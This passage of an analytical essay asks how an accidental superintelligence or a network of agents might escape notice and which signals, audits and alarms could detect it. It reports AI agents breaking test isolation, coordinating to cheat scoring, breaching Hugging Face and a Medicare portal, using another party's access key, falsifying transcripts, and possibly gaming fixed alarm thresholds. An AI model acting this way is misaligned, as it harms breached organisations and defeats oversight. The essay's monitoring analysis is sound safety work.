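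Such mistakes are easiest to make when the effects are small. If a shop's agents became brilliant at setting prices and its profits rose by 5%, the manager might credit an advertising campaign. If profits rose tenfold, the owners, competitors and tax authorities would want to know why. Similarly, economists could easily miss a system that raised annual world economic growth from 2.8% to 3%, but they would investigate if growth reached 10%.

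A network could have large effects that looked small to each person involved. Ten thousand firms might each become slightly more profitable and credit their own software. Economists who added up the gains would see that something important had happened and probably attribute it to AI. But they might see it as the combined effect of many ordinary tools, and not ask whether the network had become more capable than any organisation of people.

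Outsiders could plausibly remain unaware of a superintelligence for weeks or months if the company that built it kept quiet. Its builders could also fail to recognise it for a time, especially if they used it for one narrow job, but heavier use would make it harder to miss. Everyone could overlook it for years only if it did very little, or if it was a network whose visible effects people credited to thousands of separate programs.

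## What signs could reveal it in time?

A warning sign is useful only if somebody sees it, understands it and tells the right people while they can still act. Nobody has had to do this for a superintelligence, but in 2026 AI agents did several things that nobody had planned, and we can tell from the dates how long people took to find out.

### Detection lags in 2026

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both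 AI safety organisations.

OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, and the agents aimed to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. Their unplanned coordination was not superintelligence, but it tested how quickly people notice what a group of agents is doing.

The table compares it with three other incidents that involved OpenAI's models.

| Incident | Event | OpenAI's discovery | Public disclosure | Who noticed first |
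|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | OpenAI |
| Use of somebody else's access key to look for income data | 15 May | 25 May | September | OpenAI |
| Unrelated instructions in a model's summaries of its own work | 18 July | 9 August | September | OpenAI |

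The Hugging Face dates are from OpenAI's technical report. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on documents released in the Australian parliament. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describe the last two incidents.

Hugging Face caught the attack within days, largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face could tell AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had taken part.

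Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several earlier signs that OpenAI had missed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a monitoring alert to a test but let the test continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, then restarted its security tests two days later. According to its technical report, the leaders of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Different people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem up to six weeks before the attack, but nobody had connected them.

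The Medicare breach became public after 97 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it, in a review of billions of past agent runs, and another 29 days to tell the Australian government. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency took five days to confirm the weakness, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that an inquiry would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

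Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents too. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during tests. The earliest incident was in April, so it took at least three months to become public. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

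This list includes only incidents that somebody eventually found, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is. Several of the delays before detection were long enough for a takeoff lasting a few weeks to begin and end. However, a superintelligence might leave larger traces than a single visit to a statistics portal, and an outsider noticed the most disruptive of these incidents within days.

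### Signs of ability in a group

Tomašev and colleagues describe a patchwork AGI, in which general ability belongs to a network of agents rather than to any one of them. To recognise one, they would look for tasks that a group routinely solves but no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They also suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups can do, and how often new partnerships between agents produce new kinds of ability.

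A large group of agents can pass such a test simply by making more attempts. A fair test would compare the group with the same agents working separately and give both the same total computing power.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. The investigators based their conclusion on messages and transcripts, not a controlled comparison. The milestones were also all in one field, so they would not demonstrate general ability.

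The test works only if somebody gives the group suitable tasks, and the result can mislead people who don't know the group exists. According to Mediafax, OpenAI warned that messages between agents can undermine the assumption that test runs are independent and can give an agent more computing power than intended. A developer could then notice the improvement but credit it to one model, when many copies had achieved it together.

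Tomašev and colleagues would also watch which agents exchange messages. A patchwork AGI might appear as what they call an "intelligence core", a stable cluster of agents that share a lot of information. The researchers would pay particular attention if the group suddenly became more capable while coordinating more closely and gaining a growing share of resources.

The Hugging Face attack would have been visible in such a record. One agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. But the activity peaked on 11 July and had dropped sharply by the end of 13 July, so a detector that required a cluster to stay stable for a month would have missed it.

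OpenAI could have used a simpler alarm, one triggered by any message between agents, because isolated agents should not message each other at all. Within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had joined in and sent over a thousand messages. On an open network, where agents message each other as part of their ordinary work, an observer would first have to learn what normal traffic looks like. People can also delete, copy and restart agents, which makes it hard to tell whether a cluster is still the same one.

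A cluster shows which agents are cooperating but not what they can do together. A busy travel-booking service could look much like a patchwork AGI, so clusters would mainly show testers which groups to examine. The records also need checking, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale.

### Signs inside an AI company

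Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude leads. GovAI describes AI-led work as work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August.

A sudden rise in the share could show that a new model was able to take over research before that research had produced a successor, but it could also happen because managers decided to delegate more. The index wouldn't detect a leap in an ability unrelated to AI research, or an accident at another company.

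Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. If a new model both does the research and rates it, a higher score could come from a change in the work or in how it is rated. People could check which by rating a random sample themselves, or by having an older model rate the old and new work together.

Rating errors will matter more as the share grows. Suppose that AI does a fraction f of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then speeds up by a factor of:

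1 / (1 − f)

At 26%, the factor is about 1.35. If the rating is off by four percentage points in either direction, the factor lies between 1.28 and 1.43. At 95%, the same error would put it anywhere from 11 to 100. The index would therefore be least informative about the speed of research when a takeoff was most likely.

Another sign would be a model that improves more than its developer can explain. The developer knows how much computation it used for training and can estimate from smaller experiments how much its new methods help. If extra training computation raises a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index as much as better software does (about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain), the expected rise is:

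expected rise = 6.5 × ln(c × m) / ln(2.7)

Here c is the factor by which computation increased, and m is the factor by which known improvements in methods raised efficiency. A company that triples its computation and believes its new methods are 1.5 times as efficient should expect the score to rise by about 10 points. If it rises by 20 instead, the extra 10 points are equivalent to an unexplained, nearly fivefold improvement in efficiency.

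This calculation could alert Vinge's researcher, who has changed only a few settings and should expect almost no improvement. It would miss any ability that the index doesn't measure. It could also raise an alarm for ordinary reasons, such as a new harness or test questions that leaked into the training data, so the developer would have to use the same harness when comparing models. Outsiders can seldom do this calculation because companies rarely publish the figures it needs.

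### Signs in the economy

Economic effects are easier for outsiders to see, but they come late. If an accidental superintelligence began to raise output on 1 January, the first quarterly figures to include the change would usually appear in late April or May. Measured productivity might even fall at first. Tomašev and colleagues note that this happened when electricity and information technology spread, because companies spent heavily on reorganising before productivity rose. The early growth of a network of agents could therefore be mistaken for disappointing results from AI.

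Data about computing power would be quicker and more specific. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for a group of agents that acquires an unusually large share of computing power, or for an agent that creates new agents unusually fast. This could reveal a system that was gathering chips to improve itself, but not one inside an AI company that already owned the chips, or one that did nothing to expand.

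### Who could look

By late 2026, outside evaluators had worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, but only with the companies' agreement. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and took no payment. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and their work did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. METR later spent about 11 weeks at Anthropic, which also limited what METR could publish.

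Both visits were temporary, and the one to OpenAI began after the attack. METR has called for independent investigations that would also examine whether a behaviour emerged suddenly or unexpectedly. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. An evaluator already working at the company could start immediately and would know what normal activity looked like.

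GovAI's September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion proposes embedding auditors in leading AI companies. It also proposes requiring the companies to report how far they have automated AI research, how quickly their AI is improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in their most important research decisions. With these figures, a regulator could do some of the calculations above and compare companies. The paper also calls for companies to report incidents, according to *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026).

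OpenAI introduced a voluntary reporting system in the same month. Any employee can flag a case and ask the company to publish it, but technical staff decide whether to do so, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company can now publish a case before it has fully fixed the problem. The system might have helped in May, when one team had seen the message board but the people responsible for incidents hadn't heard of it. It still depends on someone at the company thinking an event is strange enough to report.

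A legal duty would cover companies that don't volunteer. Lawmakers have turned to compulsory audits, for example in Illinois SB 315, and the Medicare breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. But if auditors come once a year, an unexpected event at a random time will happen six months before their next visit on average. Yearly audits are better suited to checking that a company keeps good records and responds to alarms. Detecting a takeoff would require people or software to watch those records all the time.

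A regulator that received a report of an unexplained leap in capability would also need staff who could understand it the same day and had the authority to act. OpenAI's message to Australia reached the right agency but sat in a general inbox that staff checked once a day.

### Which accident would be hardest to catch

The signs suit some forms of accident better than others.

| Form of accident | Most useful signs | Who could look | Main gap |
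|---|---|---|---|
| A small change to one model | Unexplained gains, a jump in AI's share of research | The developer and evaluators inside the company | Abilities that nobody tests |
| A new assembly of known parts | Tasks that the assembly solves but no part can | Whoever assembled it | Tests that cover only the intended purpose |
| A network with many owners | Tasks that only the group can solve, stable clusters | Each owner, for its own agents | Nobody sees or tests the whole network |

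Most proposals for auditors and company reports would help with the first form. An assembly built by a firm outside the AI industry is harder to detect, because embedded evaluators will never see it. The firm can still test what it has built, and if it rents the model, the developer may notice unusual use. Neither safeguard is reliable, but both organisations at least know the system exists.

The network is the least covered, even though two of the proposed signs are designed for it. The Hugging Face attack was an easy case, since all the agents belonged to one company and ran in its testing environment. OpenAI still took 12 days from the first message to trace the attack to its own agents. If the agents had belonged to a thousand firms, no single firm would have had all the messages.

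Suppose a company runs 30% of the agents in a network and agents contact one another at random. The company can see at least one end of 51% of the connections, but both ends of only 9%. Three such companies would see both ends of 27% between them if each looked only at its own records, and 81% if they combined their records. Most of the missing information is therefore about connections between different companies' agents. Rivals have little reason to share those records and may not be legally able to.

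Tomašev and colleagues propose a controlled market in which every agent has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof record stores its transactions. Observers could then track clusters of agents from one company to another. But agents are most useful when they can act in the outside world, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that every outside connection makes the market less secure. Owners may also avoid the market if the open internet is cheaper, so the network that most needs monitoring could grow outside the market.

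### False alarms

When a test looks for a rare event, its alarms will usually be false, even if the test is fairly accurate. Suppose a regulator checks 50 large AI projects every week for ten years, for a total of 26,000 checks, and one accidental leap to superintelligence occurs in that time. If the test has a 90% chance of catching the leap and goes off by mistake in 1% of ordinary checks, the regulator should expect about 260 false alarms, and the chance that any given alarm is real is only about 0.3%.

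Requiring two signs at once would greatly reduce false alarms. If the signs were independent and equally accurate, the regulator would expect only 2.6 false alarms in ten years, and about one alarm in four would be real, but the chance of catching the leap would fall from 90% to 81%. In practice, though, two signs often share a cause. Leaked test questions, for example, would raise a model's score on several benchmarks and also make its gains look too large for its computing power.

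False alarms might be less disruptive than companies fear. If each of the 260 stopped one project for two weeks, the pauses would take up 2% of all project time. That seems reasonable for a good chance of catching an accidental superintelligence, but the pauses would hurt some companies more than others. A company that paused just before a release could lose customers to a rival that didn't.

The greater danger may be that staff get used to false alarms. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real harm. An early sign of a far more capable system could be among such incidents, and a reviewer who had already cleared a hundred harmless ones might clear it too.

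After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed how it handles unresolved alerts. Staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and the work will stop automatically if they don't resolve it, according to CyberScoop. This protects against alerts that nobody answers. On 27 June, however, someone investigated the alert and judged that the test could go on. Under the new rule, staff could still make a similar mistake and close an alert, allowing the work to continue.

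Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with smaller responses, such as slowing down a few agents or charging them more for each transaction, and stopping the whole network only in an emergency. Work would resume once people had explained the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. A false alarm does less harm when the first step is mild, so the regulator can use a more sensitive alarm. But if a takeoff lasted only days, a mild first step could use up much of the time left to act.

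Tomašev and colleagues also worry that agents will learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they want triggers that change and are kept secret from the agents' owners. But an owner who doesn't know the rule can't easily show that an alarm was false. Independent reviewers who know the rule could settle such disputes, if they worked fast enough to keep the pauses short.
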